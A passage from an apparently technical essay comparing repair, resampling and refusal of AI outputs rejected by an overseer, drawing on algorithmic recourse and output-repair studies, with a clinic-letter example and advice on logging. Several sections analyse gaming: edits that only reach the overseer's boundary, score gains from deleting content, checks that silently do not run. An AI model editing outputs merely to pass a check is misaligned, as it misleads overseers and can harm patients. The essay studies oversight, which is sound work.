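| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

The clause reduced the excess in all 50 model settings tested, lowering the average from 0.195 to 0.131. It also raised the share of programs fixed by 2.3 percentage points. Stricter instructions reduced the excess further. With Qwen3-14B, a limit of three changed lines cut it from 0.123 to 0.024, and the model fixed about as many programs as before. An operator who adds a similar clause to the AWS rewriting loop would probably get smaller edits with almost no downside.

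Using a larger model or having it reason for longer didn't reliably help. The type of bug also mattered. In a larger set of 2,000 programs, models fixed 77.8% of the bugs planted by adding or removing a "not", but these fixes added more complicated branching than fixes for any other type of bug the researchers singled out.

Even for code, the choice of measure can change which edit looks smaller. In two cases, o4-mini renamed some variables while GPT-4.1 rewrote whole statements. The renaming scored better on token count, but the rewriting scored better on CodeBLEU, a common measure of similarity between programs, because the new names broke up long matching stretches of code. Three experienced developers compared 100 other pairs of fixes, and the excess-edit measure agreed with their majority view of which was easier to review in 94.8% of the cases they could decide.

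Unnecessary edits can also introduce regressions that the tests miss. GPT-5.5 classified 530 working fixes that changed much more than necessary, and labeled about a third as altering the program's outputs or side effects. In one of these, GPT-5.5 had made a program write a single list instead of one record per line, which would break other software that reads the file line by line.

Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make smaller edits. After training on examples of minimal fixes, it fixed 93.2% of bugs of the types in the examples but only 45.8% of bugs of new types, and its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many fixes and receives a reward for each, worked better. The model trained this way fixed 78.2% of bugs of new types with an average excess of only 0.050, and its general coding score didn't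 fall.

A fix that passed the tests earned a reward of $0.1 - E$, and one that failed earned $-0.2$. A correct fix with an excess $E$ above 0.3 therefore earned less than a wrong one. That may be reasonable for keeping code easy to review, but a clinic wouldn't want its editor to leave a letter wrong because correcting it took a larger edit.

A small edit can always fix a bug planted in a correct program, but there may be no small fix for a bad program that a generator wrote itself. This could help explain why editing did so badly in Aphale and Singh's robot experiment. On real Java bugs, reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B's edits about a third smaller, but the share of bugs it fixed fell from 7.4% to 7.0%.

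### Deleting, replacing or rewriting a claim

No comparable smallest fix is available for ordinary text, so researchers compare different kinds of edit. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) does this for answers that language models based on source documents. A detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers as containing something the source didn't support. Human annotators had found unsupported content in 740 of these and none in the other 176. The detector also missed 203 faulty answers, so they were not repaired.

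A program split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims, and a language model, the verifier, estimated the probability that the source supported each one. The system then repaired the 3,014 claims with a probability below 50%, in three ways:

- Deletion removed the claim.
- Source replacement put the most similar passage from the source in its place.
- Rewriting had another model correct the claim.

The system checked each new passage for names, dates and numbers that weren't in the source, and had the verifier assess it again. If a rewrite failed, the system tried source replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim. Even in the rewriting condition, it deleted more than half of the 3,014 claims.

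One answer contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the arrest date. Deleting the claim removed both details, while rewriting it produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three language models then judged whether each complete answer still contained unsupported content.

| Version | Text kept | Judged faulty by Qwen | Judged faulty by Llama | Judged faulty by Gemma |
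|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Deletion | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Source replacement | about 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
| Rewriting | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

Deletion kept the least text and left the fewest answers with unsupported content, while rewriting did the opposite. The order was the same with all three judges, although the difference between replacement and rewriting wasn't statistically significant with Llama. The judges' percentages aren't reliable. Of the 176 answers that annotators had found clean, the judges classified only 25.6%, 21.6% and 2.3% as clean before any repair.

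Deletion was the largest edit by character count, but it was the only one that couldn't add a false claim. An operator might therefore want to count added and removed text separately. Deletion can still do harm, since the unsupported claim could be a correct warning that the source leaves out.

The system also edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers because its verifier raised false alarms. Deletion left an average of 74.6% of their text and rewriting left 90.0%. Mulakkayala and colleagues could compare 2,584 of the flagged claims with the human annotations, and 60% of those had no annotated fault, though some of the edits may have removed faults that the annotators had missed. The verifier in the cardiology study was also prone to false alarms.

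Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still useful. In one restaurant description, source replacement swapped a claim about the ambience for a sentence about the menu, and this counted as keeping the text. A system could also improve its score by deleting more of each answer, as EFEC did.

### Edits that must go together

Even with a good measure of cost, the editor may be unable to make the required edit. In recourse, *actionability* means advising only changes that the applicant can make. GenRe assigns an infinite cost to any change in a fixed attribute such as race. Similarly, the editor of a letter has no authority to change some of its text, such as the patient's diagnosis or a quoted test result. If the fault is in that text, no permitted edit will remove it, just as some policies have no k-stabilizing shield.

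Recourse should also respect *causal dependence*, so a change to one feature has to agree with its effects on others. PAR rules out combinations that break known causal relations. In a letter, the dependence is usually between a premise and its conclusion. Besides the daily alarm, the methotrexate letter might list a four-week supply of 168 tablets, based on six 2.5 mg tablets every day. The alarm and the tablet count would both have to change with the dose, so the smallest correct repair would be larger than the smallest edit that passes the clinic's rule.

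*Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents OPT-Kraken, a system that looks for linked edits of this kind. It works on optimisation problems, such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make. A language model translates the written problem into equations and then into code that solves them. In one case, the problem required $5B \ge 2A$, but both the equations and the code had $5B \le 2A$. If only the equations were corrected, the code would still give the wrong answer.

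OPT-Kraken starts with the set of places that contain the error, $W_0$, and repeatedly adds every place that has to change with them:

$$W_{k+1} = W_k \cup \{v : v \text{ must change with some } u \in W_k\}$$

The process stops when there is nothing left to add. A "contract" then lists what the repair may change and what it must leave alone, and a program rejects any edit outside those limits. A language model proposes the links, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss some.

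The test of the system used 801 outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 442 with the wrong answer and 359 with the right one. The same model also made the repairs.

| Repair method | Wrong outputs corrected | Right outputs broken |
|---|---|---|
| One request to find and fix errors | 21.3% | 0.3% |
| One request that sets out the checks in order | 25.6% | 2.8% |
| Separate diagnosis, repair and review | 26.7% | 8.4% |
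| OPT-Kraken without contracts | 24.4% | 1.1% |
| OPT-Kraken | 36.9% | 0.6% |

OPT-Kraken corrected 163 outputs and broke two. The method with a separate diagnosis and review made about as many model calls but corrected fewer outputs and broke 30. The benefit therefore came from how OPT-Kraken found errors and limited edits, not just from extra computation.

Using a stronger model didn't make simple repair requests safer. When GPT-5.6 Sol repaired its own outputs after a single request, it corrected 7.9% of the wrong ones but broke 6.6% of the right ones, so its accuracy rose only from 51.2% to 51.7%. With OPT-Kraken, it corrected 29.9% of the wrong outputs and broke none of the right ones.

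These figures depend on the final numerical answer, which can be right by luck. Four of the 359 right answers came from faulty equations or code. One omitted the requirement to use at least five large boxes, but the best solution happened to use six. Wu and colleagues therefore also had experts review 330 of the wrong outputs before and after repair, without telling them which version they were reading. The experts found that nine matched the written problem before repair and 171 after.

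Even so, 281 of the 801 final outputs gave the wrong answer, because OPT-Kraken keeps the original when no repair passes its checks. A system used for oversight would need to withhold those outputs. Wu and colleagues didn't compare OPT-Kraken with plain resampling, so the results don't show which is better.

### When no nearby version is acceptable

If OPT-Kraken finds evidence that a local edit can't be enough, for instance because a whole group of variables is missing, it discards the old equations and code and builds new ones from the problem. This is closer to resampling than to repair, although the model also receives a list of the problem's requirements.

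How often rebuilding is necessary depends on the generator. Local edits accounted for 69.9% of the successful corrections to DeepSeek's outputs, but rebuilding accounted for 73.0% for OptiMUS-0.3 and 79.2% for SAC-Opt. An operator who allowed only small edits would probably have lost many of the corrections that required rebuilding.

Some outputs have a harmful purpose that small edits can't fix. Suppose a user asks for a message that poses as a pharmacy and tells patients to send their bank details. An editor could soften the tone or remove the pharmacy's name, but the message would still be a fraud. The nearest acceptable text might be a warning about such messages, which is almost nothing like what the user wanted. Refusing would be simpler and more honest. A firm limit on edit size helps, provided that the system refuses when no version within the limit is acceptable.

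In other cases an acceptable version exists nearby, but the generator keeps returning to the error. Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia (2026) found this in *Answer Engineering* when they edited a medical model's reasoning as it was being written. The model, Meditron3-8B, had to decide how to treat patients with sudden hearing loss. In the experiment, the correct treatment was steroids for patients with a problem in the inner ear or its nerve, but not for patients whose ear doesn't conduct sound properly. Two tuning-fork tests help tell the conditions apart.

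The researchers wrote rules for the reasoning, such as not naming a diagnosis before interpreting the tests. When the model broke a rule, the system replaced the wording, inserted a required statement, or backed up slightly and had the model try other continuations. On 1,000 artificial cases of inner-ear hearing loss, the share given the right treatment rose from 25.1% to 83.5%. The edits improved the outcome in 610 cases and made it worse in 26. On 1,000 cases of the other condition, the share rose from 58.9% to 77.9%.

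Most of this improvement needed more than small edits. Replacing and inserting prepared wording raised the share for inner-ear cases only to 33.7%. In about nine in ten interventions, the full system had the model write new continuations from an earlier point, which is small-scale resampling.

In the failures, the model often repeated an error after it was corrected. In one example, the model opened with a diagnosis of inner-ear hearing loss before considering the tests. The system rejected the opening, and the model wrote nearly the same diagnosis twice more before it produced a neutral sentence. In another, the model opened neutrally but soon misread the tuning-fork tests, then misread them again after a further correction. Some repairs replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

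Lavrenko and Molodnitskaia conclude that their method works only if the reasoning can recover after a local correction. An edit changes the text the model continues from, but not its tendency to make the same mistake. That tendency matters more for an AI agent, which keeps acting after a guardrail has corrected it, than for a finished letter.

### Drawing from accepted cases

The remaining requirement from recourse is *plausibility*, which means that the changed record should resemble those of people who were accepted. A record unlike any real one may be impossible to achieve, and the classifier's output on it is less reliable. Similarly, a repaired letter should read like letters that clinicians have approved.

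Garg and colleagues used census data about income to test the effect of this requirement. One model made the actual decisions, and the recourse methods had to work with an approximation of it. The first row of the table is for the method from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*.

| Method | Average cost | Accepted by the actual model | Typical of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
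| Smallest change that the approximate model accepts | 0.31 | 51% | 76% |
| Nearest real case that was confidently accepted | 0.47 | 85% | 89% |
| GenRe | 0.69 | 100% | 98% |

The smallest changes worked only about half the time, while GenRe's were more than twice as large and always worked. On another dataset, about reoffending, choosing the nearest confidently accepted case did as well as GenRe, so GenRe's added complexity isn't always necessary.

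GenRe learns from pairs of rejected and accepted records, in which closer pairs appear more often. It aims to draw a new record $x'$ for an applicant with record $x$ from the distribution

$$R(x' \mid x) \propto e^{-\lambda\, \mathrm{cost}(x, x')}\, P(x' \mid \text{accepted}),$$

limited to records that the classifier accepts. The number $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method prefers small changes. If it is very large, GenRe returns something close to the nearest accepted record. If it is zero, the applicant's own record no longer matters, and GenRe draws from all accepted records.

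The same formula connects resampling and repair if we replace the distribution of accepted records with $G(y \mid A)$, the generator's distribution over outputs that the overseer accepts. It then describes resampling at $\lambda = 0$ and approaches nearest-edit repair as $\lambda$ grows. In the earlier five-bit example, if the rejected draft is 00100, two accepted strings, 00000 and 10100, are one bit away. The chance of drawing one of them is 12% with $\lambda = 0$, 44% with $\lambda = 1$ and 90% with $\lambda = 3$. An operator could therefore choose an intermediate $\lambda$ that favors small edits but still allows a larger one when the nearby outputs are very unusual.

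In practice, GenRe draws ten records and keeps the one that the approximate classifier scores highest. This last step selects for the overseer's approval, so it could reintroduce gaming if the overseer is poor.

PAR puts plausibility first. Instead of the cheapest change, it looks for the most typical accepted record within a limit on changes:

$$\max_{x'} \; \log p^+(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = \text{accept} \quad \text{and} \quad x' \in \mathcal{F}(x)$$

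Here $p^+$ is a model of accepted records, and $\mathcal{F}(x)$ contains the records that keep the applicant's fixed features, satisfy the causal rules and stay within the limit. The limit isn't strict, because training only penalises the system for exceeding it. The network that proposes a new record receives the applicant's fixed features, a score for how typical the whole record is and a summary of similar accepted cases. It generates the changeable values afresh, as resampling would, without directly receiving the old ones, but its training rewards it for matching them.

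Both methods could be adapted to letters if a clinic had enough approved examples, but typical letters aren't always right. Most approved letters about methotrexate would give a weekly dose, so an editor that favours typical text might "correct" a daily dose that a cancer patient needs. If the examples include every letter the overseer accepted, they will also include the ones it should have rejected.

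### Changing the filter and keeping the text

If the overseer has made a mistake, the best repair may be to leave the output alone. *Recourse for Reclamation* (Chien, McKee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a kind of recourse that lets chatbot users adjust the filter that blocked a reply. The paper addresses filters for offensive language, which often wrongly flag African American English and words for people's identities, and might block an answer to the question "What is queer theory?"

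Their filter scores the phrases in a reply from 0 to 1 by how likely they are to be offensive. The chatbot shows the reply if the highest score is below 0.35 and blocks it if the score is 0.7 or more. If the score is in between, the chatbot tells the user which phrases caused the problem and asks whether to show the reply. Users who choose to see it can also decide whether the filter should allow the phrase in future.

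Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind tried this system and an ordinary filter, and the researchers analysed the results for 27 of them. Users accepted whenever the chatbot offered to show a reply, and 68.3% of the time they also relaxed the filter for later messages. The new system's filter stepped in an average of 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 times for the ordinary one. Average usability scores were 66.8 out of 100 with the new system and 58.9 without it. With so few volunteers, all from one company, this is only early evidence that people want such control.

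The participants also found it hard to use the system to change what the chatbot wrote. That isn't surprising, because Chien and colleagues let them control which replies they saw but not how the chatbot worded them.

Relaxing the filter resolves a false alarm without editing the text, so it can't damage the text. But it also lets more bad outputs through, so whoever relaxes it has to be able to judge those outputs. Users can decide which words offend them, but a patient usually can't tell whether a dose of methotrexate is safe. If the clinic's rule rejects a correct letter to a cancer patient, a clinician should change the rule.

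## Whether a repaired output stays acceptable

A repair that passes the check today may fail after the clinic updates its overseer, or when a second reviewer reads it. Whether it still passes depends partly on its *margin*, or how far inside the overseer's accepted region it lies. The smallest edit that passes has almost no margin.

### The nearest accepted point

Take again a linear overseer, which gives an output with features $x$ the score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ and accepts it if the score is at least zero. The score rises fastest in the direction of $w$, and the shortest way into the accepted region is to add some multiple $t$ of $w$ to the draft. This changes the score to $f(x) + t\lVert w \rVert^2$, which reaches zero when $t = -f(x)/\lVert w \rVert^2$. The nearest accepted point is therefore

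$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w, \qquad \text{and its score is} \qquad f(x') = f(x) - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\lVert w \rVert^2 = 0.$$

The repaired output lies exactly on the boundary, as do actions that a machine controller projects onto the border of its safe set. The size of the edit is the distance from the draft to the boundary, $|f(x)|/\lVert w \rVert$.

Suppose an update moves the boundary by a normally distributed distance with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A repair with margin $m$ fails if the boundary moves inwards by more than $m$, which has probability $1 - \Phi(m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The table also shows what happens to a letter that the clinic keeps through five updates, if each update moves the boundary from its original position, independently of the others.

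| Margin | Rejected after one update | Accepted after all five updates | Edit cost for a draft $4\sigma$ outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% | $4\sigma$ |
| $\sigma$ | 16% | 42% | $5\sigma$ |
| $2\sigma$ | 2.3% | 89% | $6\sigma$ |
| $3\sigma$ | 0.1% | 99% | $7\sigma$ |

Each extra $\sigma$ of margin adds $\sigma$ to the size of the edit, but later additions do less to raise the chance that the output stays acceptable. A margin of $2\sigma$ makes this repair 50% larger. For a draft that started just outside the boundary, the margin would account for nearly the whole edit.

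In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula for a boundary that stays fixed while the applicant's record varies, such as when a recommended raise of $500 turns out to be $499.95. They tested this on three datasets with a linear model. After small random changes to the record, the model rejected 45–47% of the smallest recommended changes, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. Their own method aimed for a rejection rate of at most 35% and achieved 24–34%, but the changes it recommended were 1.2 to 2.9 times as large. For outputs, the equivalent is a change in context. If an overseer reads the letter together with the patient's record, a new entry in the record can change the score even if the letter stays the same.

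A margin protects against changes in the overseer, but not against faults that the overseer can't detect. Under the rule that caps the weekly total at 15 mg, the correct repair is exactly at the limit, while 2 mg every day has a margin of 1 mg and 1 mg every day has one of 8 mg. An editor that tries to increase the margin would therefore choose a daily dose instead of the correct repair.

### How often updates undo a recommended change

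Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, measured how often real changes in data undo recourse. They generated recommendations for a model trained on older data, then trained the same type of model on newer data and checked which recommendations would still work on the new model. The table shows their results for bail decisions from 1978 and 1980. One method looks for the smallest change, and the other, from Ustun and colleagues, also requires each new value to occur in the data.

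| Type of model | Accuracy, old and new | Smallest changes rejected | Ustun and colleagues' changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94%, 95% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Random forest | 99%, 99.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Boosted trees | 100%, 99.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Support vector machine | 81%, 79% | 100% | 3.1% |
| Small neural network | 99%, 99.4% | 91.4% | 19.3% |
| Larger neural network | 99%, 99.6% | 0.1% | 0% |

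The two logistic regression models were about equally accurate, yet the new one rejected nearly everything the old one had recommended, so accuracy was a poor guide to whether a recommendation would stay acceptable. On a dataset of German borrowers, where the only change was the correction of coding errors, the rejection rate ranged from 0% to 100%. It was at least 30% when the researchers moved from students in Jordan to students in Kuwait, but each group had fewer than 130 students, and this is more a change of population than an update.

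Rawal and colleagues also prove that smaller changes are more likely to fail, assuming that an update is equally likely to move the boundary in either direction. The proof doesn't establish how much more likely, and the table suggests that the type of model can matter more than the size of the change.

A bank breaks a promise whenever one of its recommendations stops working. But a clinic may update its filter to catch a fault, and then it is correct to reject an old repair. The clinic should recheck its stored letters after every update.

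### Repairs that survive a different overseer

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, introduced ROAR, which they describe as the first method to generate recourse that withstands model updates. It looks for the change that does best under the worst plausible update:

$$\min_{x''} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(f_{w+\delta}(x''), 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x'') \right]$$

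Here $\delta$ is a change to the model's weights, $\Delta$ is the set of changes the designer considers plausible, and $\ell$ is a penalty that grows as the updated model moves away from accepting $x''$. The program alternates between finding the update that is worst for the current recommendation and adjusting the recommendation to withstand that update.

Upadhyay and colleagues prove a bound on invalidation and a bound on cost. The first says that if records follow a normal distribution, some update will invalidate ordinary recourse with a probability of at least

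$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2e}{\pi}}\,\frac{\sqrt{\beta-1}}{\beta}\,e^{-\beta z^2/2},$$

where $z$ is how many standard deviations the average score lies from the boundary, and $\beta$ can be any number from 1 upwards. The best choice of $\beta$ gives 33% if the average record is on the boundary and 15% if it is one standard deviation away. Since the formula has no term for the size of the update, it can't hold for every small one.

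The second bound limits the cost of the robust change $x''$ relative to the ordinary change $x'$. With probability $1-\eta$,

$$c(x,x'') \le c(x,x') + \frac{\alpha\,(w+\delta)\cdot\mu}{\lambda\lVert w+\delta\rVert} + D\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\eta}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average record, $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two records. At 95% confidence the last term is $1.22D$, but no change can be longer than $D$. The bound therefore does little to predict how long a change will be. The measured lengths, which are for logistic regression, are more informative.

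| Change in the data | Method | Average cost | Accepted after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected credit records | Smallest change | 1.02 | 54% |
| | ROAR | 3.13 | 94% |
| Small-business loans over time | Smallest change | 3.57 | 31% |
| | ROAR | 3.14 | 98% |
| A different Portuguese school | Smallest change | 8.37 | 29% |
| | ROAR | 10.88 | 67% |

ROAR tripled the size of the change in one case and slightly reduced it in another, where the search for the smallest change had evidently not found it. On the business loans, the changes recommended by Ustun and colleagues' method had an average size of only 1.50, but the updated model accepted 16% of them.

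Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, consider models that an operator might really choose instead of arbitrary changes to the weights. Many different models usually fit the same data almost equally well. ElliCE approximates the set of these models with an ellipsoid around the best one, $\hat\theta$, and requires even the least favourable model in the ellipsoid to accept the new record:

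$$\hat\theta \cdot x' - \sqrt{2\epsilon\, x'^{\top} H^{-1} x'} \;\ge\; t$$

The first term is the best model's score, $t$ is the score needed for acceptance, and $\epsilon$ is how much worse a model's fit may be than the best model's. The square root is the required margin. $H$ measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights change, so the margin is larger for records that depend on weights the data leave uncertain. If the formula were applied to letters, an unusual one would need a larger margin than a routine one.

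In a test on diabetes data, a change counted as robust only if every model in a sample of almost equally good models accepted it. Across three ways of generating the sample, 98–99% of ElliCE's changes were robust, compared with 31–86% of ROAR's. ElliCE's changes were 16–73% larger. ElliCE's guarantee covers only the models inside its ellipsoid, not all equally good models, and for neural networks those models differ only in the last layer.

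These near-equal models are like equally accurate reviewers who have learned slightly different rules, so a letter that only just satisfies one will often fail with another. An operator who wants a repair to satisfy both could require it to pass each one by a margin. However, the judges of repaired answers in Mulakkayala and colleagues' experiment disagreed so widely that no modest margin would have satisfied them all.

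### Making a repair last

Some overseers accept only the best few candidates, so their cutoff can change. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four people apply for two places and the cutoff is a score of 0.51. Both rejected applicants follow advice to raise their scores to about 0.51 and reapply. Two newcomers also apply, and one scores higher, so one of the returning applicants is rejected again.

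In Ceccon and colleagues' simulations, only about 40% of applicants who had reached the last known cutoff and reapplied got in. Adding a fixed margin above the cutoff helped, but a program that learned which score to recommend was just as reliable, and more people managed to follow its advice. Advice that had to stay valid for five rounds instead of one was harder to follow. Similarly, a repair that must keep a text acceptable for longer has to change more of the draft. A reply that a patient reads once needs less margin than a template that the clinic will use for a year. If the system writes several drafts and sends only the one with the highest score, a repaired draft also has to outscore the others.

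Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that applicants shouldn't be solely responsible for keeping recourse valid. In experiments on 39 datasets, they found that more robust recommendations tended to push people towards the typical behaviour of the majority, and that the effort needed to follow them often rose more for minority groups. They propose that the model's owner train several equally good models at each update and deploy the one that keeps the most earlier recommendations valid.

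If a randomly chosen model would accept a particular applicant with probability $p$, at least one of $k$ models will do so with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If an applicant's chance of acceptance is $p = 0.5$, choosing among five models raises it to 97%, about as much as a margin of $2\sigma$ does. But the owner can deploy only one model for everyone. If ten applicants each have an independent 50% chance, the probability that at least one of the five models accepts all ten is only 0.5%. In Ganesh and colleagues' experiments, choosing among models helped most when a moderate share of recommendations would have survived without it.

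I would not copy this proposal directly for safety filters. A bank may owe something to an applicant who spent months following its advice, but that reason doesn't apply to a clinic filtering texts. Choosing a new filter because it accepts old repairs would also favour filters that miss the same errors as the old one. A safer version would use only letters that clinicians have confirmed as correct. Among equally accurate filters, the clinic could then choose the one that accepts the most of these letters, which would reduce false alarms.

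### When the overseer learns from repaired outputs

Repairs can also move the boundary. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) study models that a company retrains on applicants who followed its advice. In one experiment on college admissions, these applicants made up a third of the new training data. The acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for methods that aimed only at acceptance, but didn't change for the improvement-focused method, which recommends only changes to the causes of success.

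But even genuine improvements can stop leading to acceptance once a model is retrained. In one of König and colleagues' examples, a company screens software engineers, and 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified. It rejects people who have neither a degree nor much activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. These people tend to be less able to work on their own, which the company can't observe directly. If they all get a degree, only 18% become qualified, although their records now look the same as those of other graduates. Once they make up 20% of the training data, the retrained model rejects everyone with that record.

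Rejected drafts come disproportionately from hard prompts, so a repaired letter may look like any other and still be more likely to contain an error. An overseer that trains on such letters could learn to distrust ordinary ones and start rejecting good first drafts.

### Why moving cases to the boundary can add errors

A repair can be risky even if the overseer never changes. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023), in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification*, compare a classifier's error rate with and without recourse. In their model, a person arrives with features $X_0$. If the classifier rejects them, they may move to the nearest accepted point, $X$. Only then does the true outcome $Y$ occur, such as whether they repay a loan. Fokkema and colleagues analyse two extreme cases:

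- In the *compliant* case, the chance of a good outcome becomes that of people who already had the new features, $P(Y \mid X)$.
- In the *defiant* case, only the features change, and the chance of a good outcome stays at $P(Y \mid X_0)$.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best possible classifier accepts anyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, so people on its boundary repay half the time. Suppose it rejects 100 applicants, 10 of whom would have repaid. Those 10 rejections are errors. If all 100 applicants move to the boundary and get loans, there are 50 errors in the compliant case, where half of them repay, and 90 in the defiant case, where still only 10 do. Fokkema and colleagues prove that for this classifier, recourse always raises the error rate if any rejected applicants use it. In an example with two overlapping groups, the rate rises from 10% to 31% in the compliant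 case and to 50% in the defiant case.

The result depends on the classifier having been accurate. In tests on census data, the error rate of a logistic regression model rose from 21% to 30%, and that of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, rose from 18% to 76%. For boosted trees, it fell from 15% to 5% with one recourse method. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to use another classifier to estimate what would have happened to people after they changed.

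An error rate also leaves out part of the benefit. In the compliant version of the loan example, 50 people repay loans they would not otherwise have received. Whether this justifies 50 defaults depends on how much each default costs. If half of a clinic's repaired letters contained a dangerous dose, sending none of them would clearly be better.

In the compliant case, an edited letter is as likely to be right as an unedited letter that looks the same to the overseer. The defiant case is gaming. The 50% figure comes from weighting both kinds of error equally, and a clinic would presumably set a stricter threshold. If the clinic's overseer accepts only letters it estimates are at least 95% likely to be right, and those estimates are accurate, 5% of compliant repairs on the boundary will be wrong.

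A bank that expects applicants to use recourse can also move its boundary in advance. In the compliant case, this can lower the error rate, because some applicants have to improve before they get a loan. In the defiant case, the bank can at best cancel out the effect of recourse, so applicants make the effort for nothing. An operator could similarly set a stricter threshold for repairs than for first drafts, but an output edited only to pass that threshold still wouldn't be genuinely repaired.

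### Where resampled outputs lie

Resampling doesn't push drafts to the boundary, so some accepted drafts will lie just inside it and others much further in. This gives resampling an advantage if the overseer's estimates are accurate. If the overseer accepts outputs that are at least 95% likely to be good, a compliant repair on the boundary has exactly a 95% chance of being good, while a resampled output has at least that chance and usually a higher one. In the earlier condition, $q$ therefore can't be lower than $r$. Repair can still be safer if the overseer's estimates are wrong, or if the editor does more than reach the boundary, for example by taking the correct dose from the patient's record.

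Resampled outputs should also stay acceptable after an update more often than repairs on the boundary. Suppose the distances of a generator's drafts from the boundary are normally distributed with standard deviation $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ again describes how far an update moves the boundary.

| Drafts accepted before the update | Accepted drafts that fail after it | Boundary repairs that fail after it |
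|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1% | 50% |
| 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 2% | 21% | 50% |

Resampling's advantage shrinks when the generator rarely passes, because most of the drafts that pass do so only barely. Under these assumptions, a repair with a margin of $2\sigma$, which fails 2.3% of the time, would be more likely to stay acceptable than a typical resampled output from a generator that passes half the time. An operator can also require a margin from resampled drafts, but this takes more draws.

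It is unclear how far these figures apply to language models. The recourse experiments used simulations or tables of data on applicants, students and defendants, not text. Language models that edit text also don't calculate the nearest accepted point. PolicyMem's rewriter, for example, learned from the versions its assessor was most confident were safe, so its rewrites may lie well inside the boundary. To compare the methods on text, an operator could repair and, separately, resample the same rejected drafts, record the overseer's score for each result, and run all the results through the next version of the filter. People would also have to check the results for faults, since every version of the filter could miss the same error.

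## What repair does to the record and to training

A clinic can run its old repairs through a new filter only if it has kept both the repairs and the original drafts. A patient who receives a corrected letter can't tell that the first version contained an overdose, and neither can a clinician who reads only the letters that went out.

Resampling hides the same failures if the system throws away the rejected drafts. Suppose an update to the generator raises the share of bad first drafts from 10% to 20%, and the overseer, as before, misses 10% of bad drafts and rejects 5% of good ones. A clinician who reads 200 released letters would expect to find about two bad ones before the update and five after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Over 200 first drafts, the overseer's rejections would rise from 27 to 44, and a program can count rejections for every letter the clinic sends.

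If $R$ is the share of first drafts that the overseer rejects, $m$ its miss rate and $a$ its false alarm rate, the share of bad first drafts is

$$p = \frac{R - a}{1 - m - a}.$$

This gives 10% when $R$ is 13.5% and 20% when $R$ is 22%. The estimate fails if the updated generator makes new kinds of mistakes that the overseer catches more or less often than the old ones.

### What to keep

A refusal leaves one draft and one objection in the log. Resampling can add a second draft, but the two may differ in every sentence, so comparing them doesn't locate the fault. A repaired output may differ from its draft by a single word, so the change is easy to see.

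The change isn't always a correction, though. In the cardiology study, more than half of the claims that the verifier initially refuted contained no hallucination, so someone has to check a sample of the entries before anyone treats the log as a list of the generator's errors.

| Log entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Original draft | How often and how badly the generator fails |
| Objection, with the overseer's version | Which rule the draft broke, or whether it was a false alarm |
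| Change | What the repair removed, added or damaged |
| Result of the re-check | Whether the repair passed, and by what margin |
| Number of attempts | How long the system searched, and so how far to trust the result |
| Final action | Whether the patient received the draft, the repair or nothing |

Existing software can store most of this. Guardrails AI logs every failed check, even if the engineer has set it to take no action. For each check, its *Logs and History* lists the value before and after, the error message and any automatic fix. In one example, a model has to decide what to do about a grizzly bear, and the right answer is to freeze for a stated time. The log holds three raw answers. The first has no duration, the second leaves it empty, and the third gives 1. The final output gives 3, and the example doesn't show where that number came from.

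The company's technical reference, *history and logs*, describes separate fields for the raw outputs and the final output, and warns that the final output may contain "fixed" values. An application that displays only the final output therefore hides the repair, even though the log records it.

AWS also recommends keeping the prompt for each rewrite and the policy version in storage that reveals tampering. Such a log should help catch a failure described in the AWS documentation. If an engineer forgets to tag the text for an Automated Reasoning check, the request succeeds without an error but the check doesn't run, and the only sign is a usage counter that stays at zero. A "valid" result covers only the claims that the software could translate into logic, so the log should include the untranslated claims too.

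A complete log also stores dangerous drafts and patients' details. This conflicts with rules like Datadog's, which keep highly sensitive data out of logs. A clinic would have to limit who can read the drafts and how long it keeps them.

### Can anyone read the log?

In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that edits a language model's internal activity while the model writes, and logs every edit. They measured how much of the log people could interpret.

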